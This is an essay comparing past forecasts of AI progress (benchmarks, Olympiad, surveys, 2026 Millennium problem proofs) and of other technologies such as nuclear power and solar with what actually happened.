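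Researchers built simple neural networks in the 1950s, and the field has since lost interest in them twice. Banks used small networks to read cheques in the 1990s, but ten years later most specialists thought large ones were too hard to train and preferred methods with better-understood mathematics. Hinton, Bengio and LeCun were among the few who kept working on neural networks.

Opinion changed after the 2012 ImageNet contest, in which programs had to sort photographs into a thousand categories. A program made an error if its five guesses for a photograph didn't include the right category. The winner's error rate had been 28.2% in 2010 and 25.8% in 2011. In 2012 Hinton and two students, Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, entered a large neural network trained on two graphics cards made for video games. Its error rate was 15.3%, while the runner-up's was 26.2%.

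That improvement equaled more than four years of progress at the earlier rate, so it counts as a discontinuity, although the earlier rate is based on only two contests. It is weaker evidence about forecasting, because specialists had underrated the method but no well-known forecast had put a date on an error rate of 15%. Specialists also changed their minds quickly, and within two years nearly all the leading entries were neural networks.

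Forecasts about the board game Go did include dates. In 2014 Rémi Coulom's program Crazy Stone beat a professional who had given it a four-stone head start. Coulom told Wired magazine that a machine might win without a head start in ten years, though he said he did not like making predictions. The philosopher Nick Bostrom reached about the same date that year by extrapolating the yearly improvement of Go programs. But in October 2015 AlphaGo, a DeepMind program that combined neural networks with search, beat the European champion, and in March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world, by four games to one.

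Coulom and Bostrom each overestimated the wait by about eight years. Neither said how confident he was, so we can't calculate an arrival percentile, and "maybe ten years" is consistent with a fair chance of two. They extrapolated from the progress of small teams that used a different method and far less computing power.

Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, ran a more careful test in 2021. He paid for a contest in which experienced forecasters predicted scores on several benchmarks, including MATH, a set of 12,500 problems from school mathematics competitions. The best model at the time solved 6.9% of them. The forecasters expected about 13% by June 2022, 21% by 2023, 31% by 2024 and 52% by 2025, and Steinhardt was surprised that they expected so much. At the end of June 2022, Google announced Minerva, a language model with extra training on scientific text, which scored 50.3%,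 close to what the forecasters had expected for 2025.

On MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, the forecasters predicted a top score of 57%, and the best model scored 67.5%. They were nearly right about a video-recognition benchmark and overestimated progress on one that measures resistance to deliberately misleading images. Both big misses were on tests of language models.

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey of dangers from AI, cites Steinhardt's contest and argues that experts underestimated progress even more than the forecasters did. It also describes a later jump on ARC-AGI, a benchmark of abstract puzzles. OpenAI's models rose from 0% in 2020 to 5% in 2024, and then o3 scored 87.5% in December 2024. At the earlier rate of 1.25 points a year, that last gain would have taken 66 years. A straight line through early scores predicts later ones poorly, though, because a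 score limited to between 0 and 100 often stays near the bottom while models improve and then rises steeply.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

In 2022 the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament gathered 169 superforecasters and domain experts to answer 172 questions about AI, climate, nuclear war and pandemics. Its organisers wanted to know whether people with opposing views could persuade one another, and whether accuracy on short-range questions went with any particular view of long-range risk. By mid-2025, 38 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute, in *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to what happened on four AI questions:

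| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading comprehension) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Mathematical Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Experts and superforecasters both expected slower progress than occurred, and the superforecasters underestimated it by more. *The AI Risk Spectrum* reverses this ranking and describes the experts as less accurate.

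The Olympiad row needs separate treatment, since that question has an answer only because AI won early. The three benchmark questions had fixed dates, so they would have resolved whatever happened. If we read those three probabilities as the chance of a score at least as high as the actual one, the superforecasters' add up to 0.366. Three independent values from a calibrated forecaster would have a sum that low only about once in 120 tries. The experts' add up to 0.899, and a sum that low would come up about once in eight tries. The benchmark questions are therefore strong evidence that the superforecasters were miscalibrated, but only mild evidence that the experts were. Even the evidence against the superforecasters is weaker than it looks, because the same language models set the records on all three tests, so the three values are not independent.

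The same people overestimated progress in climate technology. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Superforecasters expected machines that take carbon dioxide directly from the air to capture 0.32 million tonnes a year, and experts expected 0.60 million, but the machines captured 0.01 million. A general habit of underestimating technology can't explain errors in both directions.

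The climate figures also make the experts' lead on AI look less impressive. Experts expected faster progress than superforecasters did in AI, where progress was fast, but also in hydrogen and carbon capture, where it was slow. They may have understood AI better, or they may just have been more optimistic about technology in general and happened to be right about AI. Across all resolved questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

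Individual forecasters did no better than two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. The Institute explains that many questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that moved slowly, which suits such rules. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy substantially, but it still did not beat extending the trend. Short-range accuracy was almost uncorrelated with views on catastrophe by 2100, so the superforecasters' poor results on AI benchmarks don't discredit their views on long-term risk, and their general reputation does little to support those views.

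### What the Olympiad gold showed

The 2.3% is the most quoted number from the tournament, but Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) makes a good argument that the medal itself meant little. It examines how hard the problems were, using ratings by Evan Chen, a coach of the American team, whose scale puts an easy problem at 5 and a "brutal" one at 50. An Olympiad has six problems, usually two easy, two medium and two hard. In 2025 the ratings were 5, 20, 25, 15, 15 and 50. Experimental systems from Google and OpenAI both solved the first five problems and failed on the sixth, and five was just enough for gold.

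AI had already solved harder problems than those five. Google's AlphaProof, a specialised system, had solved a problem rated 40 for difficulty at the 2024 Olympiad, and in May 2025 Google had reported that another of its models solved one rated 30 from the American national contest. Epoch AI reviewed the solutions and found that the five problems could mostly be solved by doing the obvious thing. The sixth needed creativity, abstraction and a long argument together, and no system even found the right answer. The systems' reliability impressed Epoch AI. With one attempt at each problem, they wrote five proofs without a logical gap.

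Epoch AI argues convincingly that the medal revealed no new ability in July 2025, but that doesn't settle whether people in 2022 had underestimated AI. If models could already solve problems this hard some months earlier, the ability arrived even sooner than the medal did. Luck matters more to that question, because with the usual two hard problems the systems might have fallen short and had to wait for the next year's contest. Luck may therefore have brought the date forward by a year, but a forecaster who gives an event only a 2.3% chance by 2025 usually expects it well after 2026.

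### Surveys of AI researchers

AI Impacts, a research group, has surveyed researchers who publish at leading AI conferences and who, unlike most superforecasters, build AI systems. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues compare 738 responses from the summer of 2022 with 2,778 from October 2023. The combined forecast in the first survey gave an even chance that by 2060 machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. In the second survey, that date was 2047, thirteen years earlier, after moving only one year between 2016 and 2022. ChatGPT and GPT-4 both came out between the 2022 and 2023 surveys.

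A revision that large shows that the year's events surprised the researchers, but not that the new date is right. Their answers about specific tasks, such as folding laundry or writing a hit song, changed much less. For the 32 tasks that appeared in both years, the expected date became one year earlier on average, though for eleven of them it became later.

By contrast, researchers in 2022 and 2023 gave later dates than those in 2016 for 15 of the 18 tasks in the original survey. Part of this shift was unavoidable, since anyone who had given a task some chance of being feasible by 2022, and thought it still wasn't, had to move that probability to later years. But it also means that, by researchers' own later judgement, the 2016 forecasts were often too early.

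Survey dates depend heavily on method. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, warns that such surveys may attract researchers who are optimistic about AI, although Grace and colleagues found that most groups responded at similar rates. The wording of the questions had a larger effect. Respondents asked for the year with a 50% chance gave a combined date 17 years away, while those asked for probabilities in fixed years gave one 34 years away. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, reworked the 2023 data, mainly by merging the questions about tasks and occupations and combining answers by their median, and got 2073 instead of 2047. None of this undermines the thirteen-year shift, because Grace and colleagues processed both sets of answers the same way, but it does make 2047 an unreliable date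 for scoring forecasters.

The question about unsolved mathematics is easier to score. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) report in the preprint of the same paper that researchers in 2023 expected AI to need 22 years to prove theorems worth publishing in a top mathematics journal, and 27 years to solve a long-standing open problem such as a Millennium Prize problem. The Clay Mathematics Institute chose the seven Millennium Prize problems in 2000 and offered a million dollars for each. AI Impacts asked again in December 2024 and published the results in 2026. Benjamin Todd (2026) reports in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that the median answer of more than a thousand researchers was about 2054. Another year of progress had therefore not brought the expected date any closer.

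### Mathematics in 2026

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and for about ninety years mathematicians had not known whether a smooth flow can break down. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI published a solution. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof by an internal AI system that a smooth flow can develop a singularity, a point where the equations stop making sense, in a finite time. OpenAI published the proof with a version in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of an argument.

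The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026) reports that OpenAI set a new model to work on all six unsolved Millennium problems on 1 September. The effort grew from about a hundred copies of the model to as many as 10,000, which worked for about 88 hours and exchanged 2.7 million messages. "We didn't expect it to solve any," said Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher. OpenAI's staff still expected to fail a week before the announcement, even though they knew more about the model than any outside forecaster could.

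A dispute over credit followed. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had spent nearly a year on closely related problems with the help of AI models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Buckmaster said that OpenAI had begun only after receiving information about their work. OpenAI replied that neither its researchers nor its agents saw any of that work before its public release. The dispute affects who deserves credit but hardly changes the date, since both efforts relied heavily on AI.

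On 20 November, Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He released it as 17 million lines of Lean, without an ordinary paper. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) reports that he developed the proof with Anthropic's model Claude over roughly six weeks. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) adds that Alpöge and Buckmaster announced a stronger Navier–Stokes result the same day, which would have been major news on its own.

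Nobody could read 17 million lines, but checking the proof didn't require it. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes what volunteers checked within a day. Experts had already vetted the statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, the shared library of mathematics written in Lean. Dozens of people compiled Alpöge's code and got the same output file. Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem he had proved was exactly Mathlib's statement. Several separate checkers, some written in other programming languages, then verified the proof. Two of these checkers have themselves been mathematically proved unable to accept a false proof.

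So the median researcher surveyed in December 2024 expected this event around 2054, and it happened 21 months after the survey. We can estimate the arrival percentile only roughly, because the median doesn't tell us the rest of the forecast. A forecaster who thought the chance was the same every year, with a median thirty years away, would have given it about 2.3% a year, or 4% over 21 months. One who expected the chance to grow as AI improved would have given less than 4%.

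A better figure comes from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute set up in 2025 to question AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public every month. The panel's white paper, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), reports that the median expert gave a 10% chance that AI would solve, or substantially assist in solving, a Millennium problem by 2027, and a 60% chance by 2040. The arrival percentile is therefore at most 0.1, even though the question also counted substantial assistance. Todd, who was also on the panel, gave 7% by the end of 2027, which he now calls "woefully off". He names Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, as one of the few who predicted the breakthrough. When Schmidt did so in July 2025, Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of deep learning, called it "pure fantasy".

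### LEAP's other questions and Todd's scorecard

Few LEAP questions have resolved, but on several of them AI passed the forecasts almost immediately. In late 2025, the panel's median expert expected the best score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* notes that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. The apparent five-year error may reflect a difference of only a few problems. A reader commented below the post that the set had only fifteen. GPT-5.2 had solved five of them, and earlier models had together already solved three.

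The panel also predicted time horizons, which METR, a research organisation, estimates by giving models software tasks of varying length. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in hours of a skilled person's work, at which it succeeds 80% of the time. In April and May 2026, when the longest horizon was an hour and a half, the median expert predicted 3.4 hours by the end of the year. The survey was still open on 8 May when METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. In under three weeks, the longest horizon had grown by more than four-fifths of the increase expected by December.

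Experts and superforecasters have both raised their ratings of how important AI will be by 2040. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares ratings that the same people gave on a ten-point scale in mid-2025 and nine months later. Experts' ratings rose from 7.86 to 8.06, and superforecasters' rose about twice as much, from 7.50 to 7.89.

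Todd's October 2026 scorecard compares forecasts like these with about eighteen months of results. He finds that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, AI experts underestimated it less, and only the heads of AI companies mostly overestimated it. This finding favors his own March 2025 argument that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility, but he also lists his errors. In August 2025 he predicted that AI would solve 32% of FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard problems with known answers, by the end of 2026, and 97% by 2030. AI had reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Results fell within his stated range for three of his five formal forecasts, and progress was much faster than he predicted for the other two.

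Forecasters underestimated both AI companies' revenue and the use of AI at work. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined annualised revenue (a month's sales multiplied by twelve) of $90 billion by the end of 2026, and the two companies had passed $100 billion by July. Most forecasters expected people to use AI for 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, and the figure was 5.7%. These measures are harder to dismiss than benchmark scores, which companies can train their models to raise.

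### Forecasts that were about right, or too fast

Some people did foresee the pace of 2025. AI Digest, a group that explains AI developments, surveyed 421 people about the year ahead. Epoch AI compared their median forecasts with the results:

| Question | At the start | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; 1 is a human expert's standard) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
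| SWE-bench Verified (fixing faults in real software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (computer-security contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

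Epoch AI's conclusion that forecasters were mostly right about benchmarks is a little generous. Epoch called the OSWorld forecast fairly close based on a result of 66.3%, which it later corrected to 72.6%. On the final figures, two median forecasts were almost exact, one was 7 points too high, and two were 13 and 20 points too low. That is still a good record for a year in which the best FrontierMath score rose twentyfold. The revenue forecast was much worse, even though an outdated starting figure caused some of the error.

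The respondents were an unusual group who came mostly through AI Digest's newsletter and X posts, and half of them expected machines to do every task better than people by 2030. According to *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Dean and Lifland, 2025), the survey ran from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025, and OpenAI announced o3 while it was open. This helped those who answered late, because they knew that o3 had already raised the FrontierMath record to about 24%.

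Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecasting researcher who came third in the survey, had answered it a week before that announcement. Cotra's forecasts for 2025 were too low on one benchmark, FrontierMath, and too high on almost all the others. The revenue forecast was far too low. Cotra also listed five things that AI probably wouldn't be able to do by the end of 2026, and expected to be right about four. One was to write a paper from scratch that a top journal in mathematics or theoretical computer science could publish. The Navier–Stokes proof met that description by September, so Cotra was too pessimistic about mathematics in 2026 despite having been too optimistic about most benchmarks in 2025.

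The AI 2027 scenario is a clearer case of a forecast that ran ahead of events. Published in 2025 by a small group called the AI Futures Project, it describes in detail how AI takes over AI research and becomes superintelligent during 2027. The group's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) compared the scenario with the first year of events and found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. At that rate, a change predicted to take 12 months would take about 18. The scenario predicted that the best SWE-bench Verified score would reach 85% by mid-2025, but the actual best was 74.5%. It also overestimated how much AI would speed up AI research, though OpenAI's revenue slightly exceeded the prediction.

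The group got 65% by averaging the categories. Averaging the individual predictions gives 75%, but seven of the fifteen concerned computing power, and the group did not want that subject to dominate. By October 2026, Todd put the pace of progress at 70 to 90% of the scenario's, with Anthropic's revenue at about $65 billion, compared with the $38 billion the scenario had given the leading company for September. AI 2027 was too fast, but most other forecasts were too slow by a larger margin.

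Company leaders made bolder claims and often missed their dates. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) marks three predictions for 2025 as failures: AI writing 90% of code (Dario Amodei of Anthropic), AI agents joining the workforce (Sam Altman of OpenAI), and AI smarter than any human (Elon Musk). The site collects the "loudest" predictions, so we can learn little from it about the average one. Its verdict on Altman is also debatable, because the AI Futures Project made a claim that is hard to distinguish from his, that coding agents would work more like employees in 2025, and judged it fairly accurate. Todd's rule of thumb is that what company leaders promise in six months comes in six to eighteen. The wait can therefore be three times as long as promised, which is a large error in proportion, but the delay is at most a year.

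Most forecasters also expected AI to have no large effect on economic output or employment by now, and Todd finds that they were right. He wrote in 2025 that most of the economy would probably carry on as normal for a while, and it has. Someone who followed only the benchmarks might well have predicted a large effect.

### Which forecasts progress outran

Progress exceeded the forecasts most clearly in mathematics, on the MATH benchmark in 2022, at the Olympiad in 2025 and, by the widest margin, on unsolved problems in 2026. Results in programming were mixed. In 2025, scores on SWE-bench Verified rose more slowly than AI enthusiasts expected, but by early 2026 LiveCodeBench Pro scores and METR's time horizons exceeded what LEAP's experts expected. Revenue was higher than nearly everyone forecast in 2025 and 2026. AI's effects on output and jobs did not exceed the forecasts.

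The accuracy of a forecast depended as much on who made it as on what it was about. At the start of 2025, AI Digest's respondents correctly predicted that FrontierMath scores would reach 40% by December. Todd, who was more optimistic than most of the LEAP panel, had seven more months of evidence when he predicted in August that scores would reach only 32% by the end of 2026. Superforecasters, most academic researchers and the typical LEAP expert underestimated AI. The people who follow AI most eagerly were close on several benchmarks in 2025 but far too low on revenue.

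There were also fewer independent surprises than missed forecasts. Larger language models account for the MATH and MMLU results of 2022. Reasoning models, which companies train to work through a problem at length before answering, appeared in late 2024 and account for most of the later results that beat the forecasts, from the Olympiad medal to the Navier–Stokes proof.

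## Technologies that came late, and how often forecasts err each way

The officials who ran nuclear energy after the war expected far too much of it, although physicists in the 1930s had underestimated it. This weakens the premise that experts dismiss major technologies shortly before they arrive. If experts also announce technologies decades too soon, we can't use Rutherford's remark to predict which way the next forecast will be wrong.

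### Nuclear power and fusion

In September 1954 Lewis Strauss, chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, told a gathering of science writers that their children would enjoy electricity "too cheap to meter". This forecast is nearly impossible to score because Strauss gave no date more specific than the next generation and didn't say whether he meant fission or fusion. Fusion, the joining of light nuclei that powers the Sun, was then the subject of secret research at his agency.

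Forecasts of nuclear capacity from the 1960s and 1970s were much too high. In 1974 the International Atomic Energy Agency projected that the world might have as much as 4,450 gigawatts by 2000, but the actual figure was about 350 (a large reactor produces roughly one gigawatt). The US Atomic Energy Commission expected about a thousand American reactors by then, and the country had 104. *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (Muehlhauser 2019) quotes a 1967 forecast that installed power in the European Economic Community, evidently meaning nuclear power, would grow a hundredfold to 370 gigawatts by 2000. The six countries that were members in 1967 had about 90 gigawatts in 2000.

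These forecasts were too high by factors of roughly four to thirteen. Reactors were already producing electricity commercially in 1967, so uncertainty about the physics does not explain the errors. The forecasters knew far more about their subject than Rutherford had known about his, but they made a larger error than most of the physicists of 1939.

Fusion has been late for longer. Homi Bhabha, who led India's nuclear programme, predicted at a United Nations conference in 1955 that people would learn to control it within two decades. In 1976 American planners drew up schedules for several levels of spending. The largest budget would have produced a demonstration plant around 1990, and the smallest would never have produced one. Congress never approved anything like the largest budget, so the 1990 forecast was never tested. In December 2022 a laboratory in California got more energy out of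 a fuel pellet than its lasers had delivered to it, but the lasers drew about a hundred times as much energy from the grid as the pellet released. As of 2026, no power station runs on fusion.

Some people did foresee this. Open Philanthropy, the foundation where Luke Muehlhauser did his research, had a set of old forecasts checked. One little-known forecast in the set correctly predicted that fusion would not be a significant source of energy in 2000.

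### AI before deep learning

Early AI researchers were usually too optimistic about their field. In July 1958 the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt and the US Navy, which funded him, showed reporters the perceptron, a simple neural network simulated on a large IBM computer. After fifty attempts it learned to tell cards marked on the left from cards marked on the right. The New York Times reported that the Navy expected the machine to "walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself and be conscious of its existence". Neural networks descended from the perceptron can now see, talk and write. Rosenblatt had picked a promising method, but it needed more than fifty years of work and vastly more computing power.

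Also in 1958, Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, who had written some of the first AI programs, published predictions for the next ten years, including that a computer would be world chess champion and that a computer would discover and prove an important new theorem. IBM's Deep Blue beat the champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. A reasonable candidate for the theorem is the Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem about sixty years old that a program solved in 1996. Both events took nearly four times as long as Simon and Newell had allowed. In 1965 Simon predicted that machines would be able to do any work a man can do within twenty years. Even if Brockman is right that the AGI era began in September 2026, Simon's date was 41 years too early.

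Marvin Minsky of MIT wrote in his 1967 book that researchers would substantially solve the problem of artificial intelligence within a generation. In 1970, Life magazine quoted him as expecting a machine with the general intelligence of an average person in three to eight years, though he later said the magazine had misquoted him. The forecast in Life was wrong, and so was the one in his book, since researchers had still not substantially solved the problem more than half a century later.

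Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, examine the proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, which gave the field its name. Its organisers thought ten people could make significant progress in two months on problems such as getting machines to use language. The three researchers call this prediction wildly inaccurate, but argue that it would have seemed the most reliable estimate at the time because it came from the people who knew most about computers. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, an outsider whom AI researchers disliked, did much better by predicting that their methods would run into trouble. However, he scorned how badly computers played chess in 1965, and lost a game to one in 1967.

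Two of the same researchers, Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala, had also looked beyond famous examples. For a 2012 paper, they took a library of 257 statements about the future of AI, made from 1950 onwards, and found 95 that gave a date for human-level AI. They reduced each forecast to a single year, and more than a third of those years fell 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made. People in both the 1960s and the 2000s put AI about twenty years away.

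Armstrong and colleagues report that the dates showed no sign of converging over time, and that experts' predictions looked no different from non-experts'. Most of the 95 dates had not yet passed, so the study provided little evidence about their accuracy. But predictions made over fifty years can't all have been good if they kept putting AI twenty years away, and the lack of difference between the groups suggests that expertise in AI gave people little knowledge of when it would succeed. The sample also leaves out people who thought the date was too uncertain to publish a prediction.

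### Driverless cars and radiologists

Some applications of deep learning have also arrived later than promised. In 2012 Google co-founder Sergey Brin said that ordinary people would be able to use driverless cars within five years. Waymo, a Google offshoot, opened a driverless service to the public in part of the Phoenix area in October 2020. By early 2026 it was providing several hundred thousand paid trips a week in a handful of American cities. Elon Musk said in 2019 that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road in 2020. Tesla's first paid service began in Austin in June 2025, with a small number of cars and an employee in each.

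How late driverless cars are depends on what we count as their arrival. Brin forecast when ordinary people would have access to them, and some did eight years after his forecast, three years later than he predicted. A forecast that most people would give up driving by 2020 would still not have come true.

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton told a conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists, because it was "completely obvious" that deep learning would do better than them within five years, though he added that it might take ten. Ten years have now passed, and regulators have cleared hundreds of AI tools for reading scans. Some match specialists at particular tasks, such as spotting one disease on one kind of image. But American hospitals offered a record number of radiology training places in 2025 and still struggled to fill jobs. Hinton told the New York Times that year that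 he had spoken too broadly, had meant only image analysis, and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

In 2016 Hinton probably knew as much as anyone about what neural networks could do. His forecast about image-reading was much better than his advice about training doctors, which would have left hospitals short of staff if they had followed it.

### Solar power came early

Official forecasters have repeatedly made the opposite mistake with solar power. In 2009 the International Energy Agency, which advises rich countries' governments on energy, projected 244 gigawatts of solar capacity worldwide by 2030. The world passed that figure in 2016. The agency raised its projections in its next few reports, but actual growth exceeded those too.

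Forecasts of cost were just as far off. Rupert Way and colleagues at Oxford collected 2,905 projections of how fast the cost of solar installations would fall between 2010 and 2020 for *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* (2022). The average projected fall was 2.6% a year, and all were below 6%. Costs actually fell by 15% a year. Over ten years, an annual fall of 2.6% cuts the cost by 23%, one of 6% by 46%, and one of 15% by 80%.

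The agency defends its scenarios by saying that they show where existing policies would lead and are not forecasts. That excuses some of the error in its capacity projections, since governments kept adding subsidies. It is a weaker excuse for the cost projections, which came from many different groups. Solar power had been getting cheaper at a fairly steady rate since the 1970s, and extending that trend would have been more accurate than nearly all of those projections.

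Even within energy, official forecasts were far too high for nuclear power and far too low for solar. The forecasters in the 2022 tournament were also too optimistic about hydrogen and carbon capture.

### Counting instead of collecting anecdotes

A few researchers have scored large batches of old forecasts. Albright's *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (2002) used a list from *The Year 2000*, a 1967 book by the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener. *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (2013), by Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, drew on government, industry and academic documents. Kott and Perconti's *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (2018) took predictions about warfare in 2020 from five publications of the 1990s, including a novel.

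| Study | Forecasts | What counted as right | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Albright | 100 innovations "very likely" by 2000 | Eight judges' average rating was "good" or better on a five-point scale | About 45% right |
| Fye and colleagues | Hundreds of forecasts with a predicted year | The event came close to that year, within 30% of the time between forecast and predicted date | 38–39% right up to ten years ahead, 14% right beyond that; as many too early as too late |
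| Kott and Perconti | 81 statements about military technology in 2020 | A tested system existed, or was on sale or in use, anywhere by 2020 | Average score 0.76 out of 1 |

Kahn and Wiener's 45% success rate would be respectable for guesses, but they claimed more confidence than that. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, notes that they said they would probably agree with 90 to 95% of the estimates. They may have meant only that each innovation had a good chance. But they also listed 25 "less likely" innovations, which they rated at even odds, give or take a factor of five. That implies probabilities between 17% and 83%, so each of the hundred innovations on the main list should have been above 83%. On this reading, they expected at least 83 successes and got about 45.

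The judges gave some of their best ratings to the business use of computers and to satellite broadcasts received at home, and some of their worst to human hibernation and to the use of nuclear explosives for mining and power generation. Kay (1998), in *The future is not what it used to be*, concludes that anyone who extrapolated from the pace of change in 1966 would have expected far more change than happened, except in electronics.

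Kott and Perconti's forecasters look much more accurate than those whom Fye and colleagues studied, but differences in scoring could explain most of the gap. If someone predicted in 1996 that a weapon would exist in 2020, Fye and colleagues would allow an error of 30 percent of those 24 years, or about seven years, and so mark the forecast right only if the weapon appeared between 2013 and 2027. Kott and Perconti would mark it right if the weapon appeared at any time up to 2020, including 1999. They also required only a tested prototype, not one that any army had adopted, and ten senior scientists employed by the US Army judged the forecasts. The 1990s authors also disagreed with one another. Two of them expected aircraft to carry lasers that could destroy other aircraft, while a third said that laser weapons would not be available on aircraft at all.

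The 30% rule gives a forecast two years ahead a margin of about seven months and a forecast twenty years ahead a margin of six years. Long-range forecasts still missed far more often, despite their wider margins. Fye and colleagues concluded that these forecasts did worse than random guesses, although Muehlhauser doubts that they modelled a random guess sensibly.

In all three studies, forecasts about computing did better than forecasts about other things. Albright found that about 80% of the predictions on computers and communications were correct, compared with fewer than half in other fields. Kott and Perconti's average score was 0.87 for sensors, communications and electronic warfare, and 0.65 for guns, armour and vehicles. Albright attributes the difference to computers already getting steadily cheaper and more powerful by 1967, which gave people a trend to extend. That explanation fits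 solar power, where forecasters mostly ignored an existing trend, and the failures in early AI, where Simon and Minsky had no trend in intelligence to extend.

Fye and colleagues also found that events predicted by experts were the most likely to happen eventually, but that forecasts based on numerical trends were more accurate about timing. Hinton on radiology is a fair example of an expert who was good at predicting what would happen but not when. New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026) describes the wider project, which a defence contractor carried out for the Pentagon. The project's analysts extracted 2,279 forecasts from 300 documents and could verify 1,055. They could not build a model that predicted which forecasts would succeed, because too much of the variation looked random.

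### How well can these studies measure early and late?

Only Fye and colleagues measured errors in both directions, and they found no tendency to predict technologies too early or too late. Albright's judges could mark an innovation as "not yet", but they had no rating for one that arrived much sooner than expected. Kott and Perconti counted early arrivals as successes. Neither study could count technologies that nobody had predicted, and Kott and Perconti admit that missing a technology is as serious as wrongly predicting one.

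Even the balance that Fye and colleagues found may understate how often forecasts are too optimistic. If the researchers left out events that had still not happened, they left out the forecasts that were most clearly too optimistic.

Muehlhauser looked for better evidence in 2019 and concluded that he could learn little from the old forecasts. Many were too vague to judge. One from 1964 was for a central data store with "wide access" between 1971 and 1991. The internet might fit that description in any of several decades, depending on how many users count as wide access. Hardly any of the forecasts included probabilities. Most had nothing to compare them with, so a high score might show only that the forecaster had picked easy questions. Few forecasters had reason to think anyone would check their accuracy.

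His foundation paid for a new study of more than 400 long-range forecasts, which had problems too. One forecast, made in 1975, correctly described the antennas that a space-communication network would have in 1985, but the study marked it as wrong by 13 years because the network had already had those antennas in 1972. Another predicted that 55.2% of Canadian women would be in registered employment in 1990. The true figure was 58.5%, and the study marked this forecast as a failure because the share had passed 55% five years earlier. Both count as technologies that came faster than predicted, although neither forecaster had been much surprised.

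Long-range forecasts can still be accurate. A 1980 forecast of the world's population in 2000, 6.35 billion, was only about 3% too high. But population is relatively easy to forecast, because births and deaths change slowly and forecasters can count the people already alive. Muehlhauser found no large study of varied long-range forecasts that avoided all of his objections.

### Jumps above the trend

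AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) looks for discontinuities in the history of technology. It avoids the problem of vague forecasts by studying measurements instead. The researchers extended the past rate of progress from the previous record and calculated how many years earlier than that trend predicted the next record came.

*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) covers 38 trends (37 by another of its counts), 20 of which had at least one jump of more than ten years of progress. The paper lists ten events that each clearly brought more than a century of progress at once, including an Egyptian pyramid, the first two telegraph cables across the Atlantic, the first non-stop transatlantic flight, the intercontinental missile and nuclear weapons.

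Over about a thousand years before 1945, chemists improved explosives from roughly half the power of TNT, weight for weight, to about twice its power. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* estimates that this jump equalled around 7,000 years of progress at the earlier rate, and other ways of drawing the trend give more than 3,000 years.

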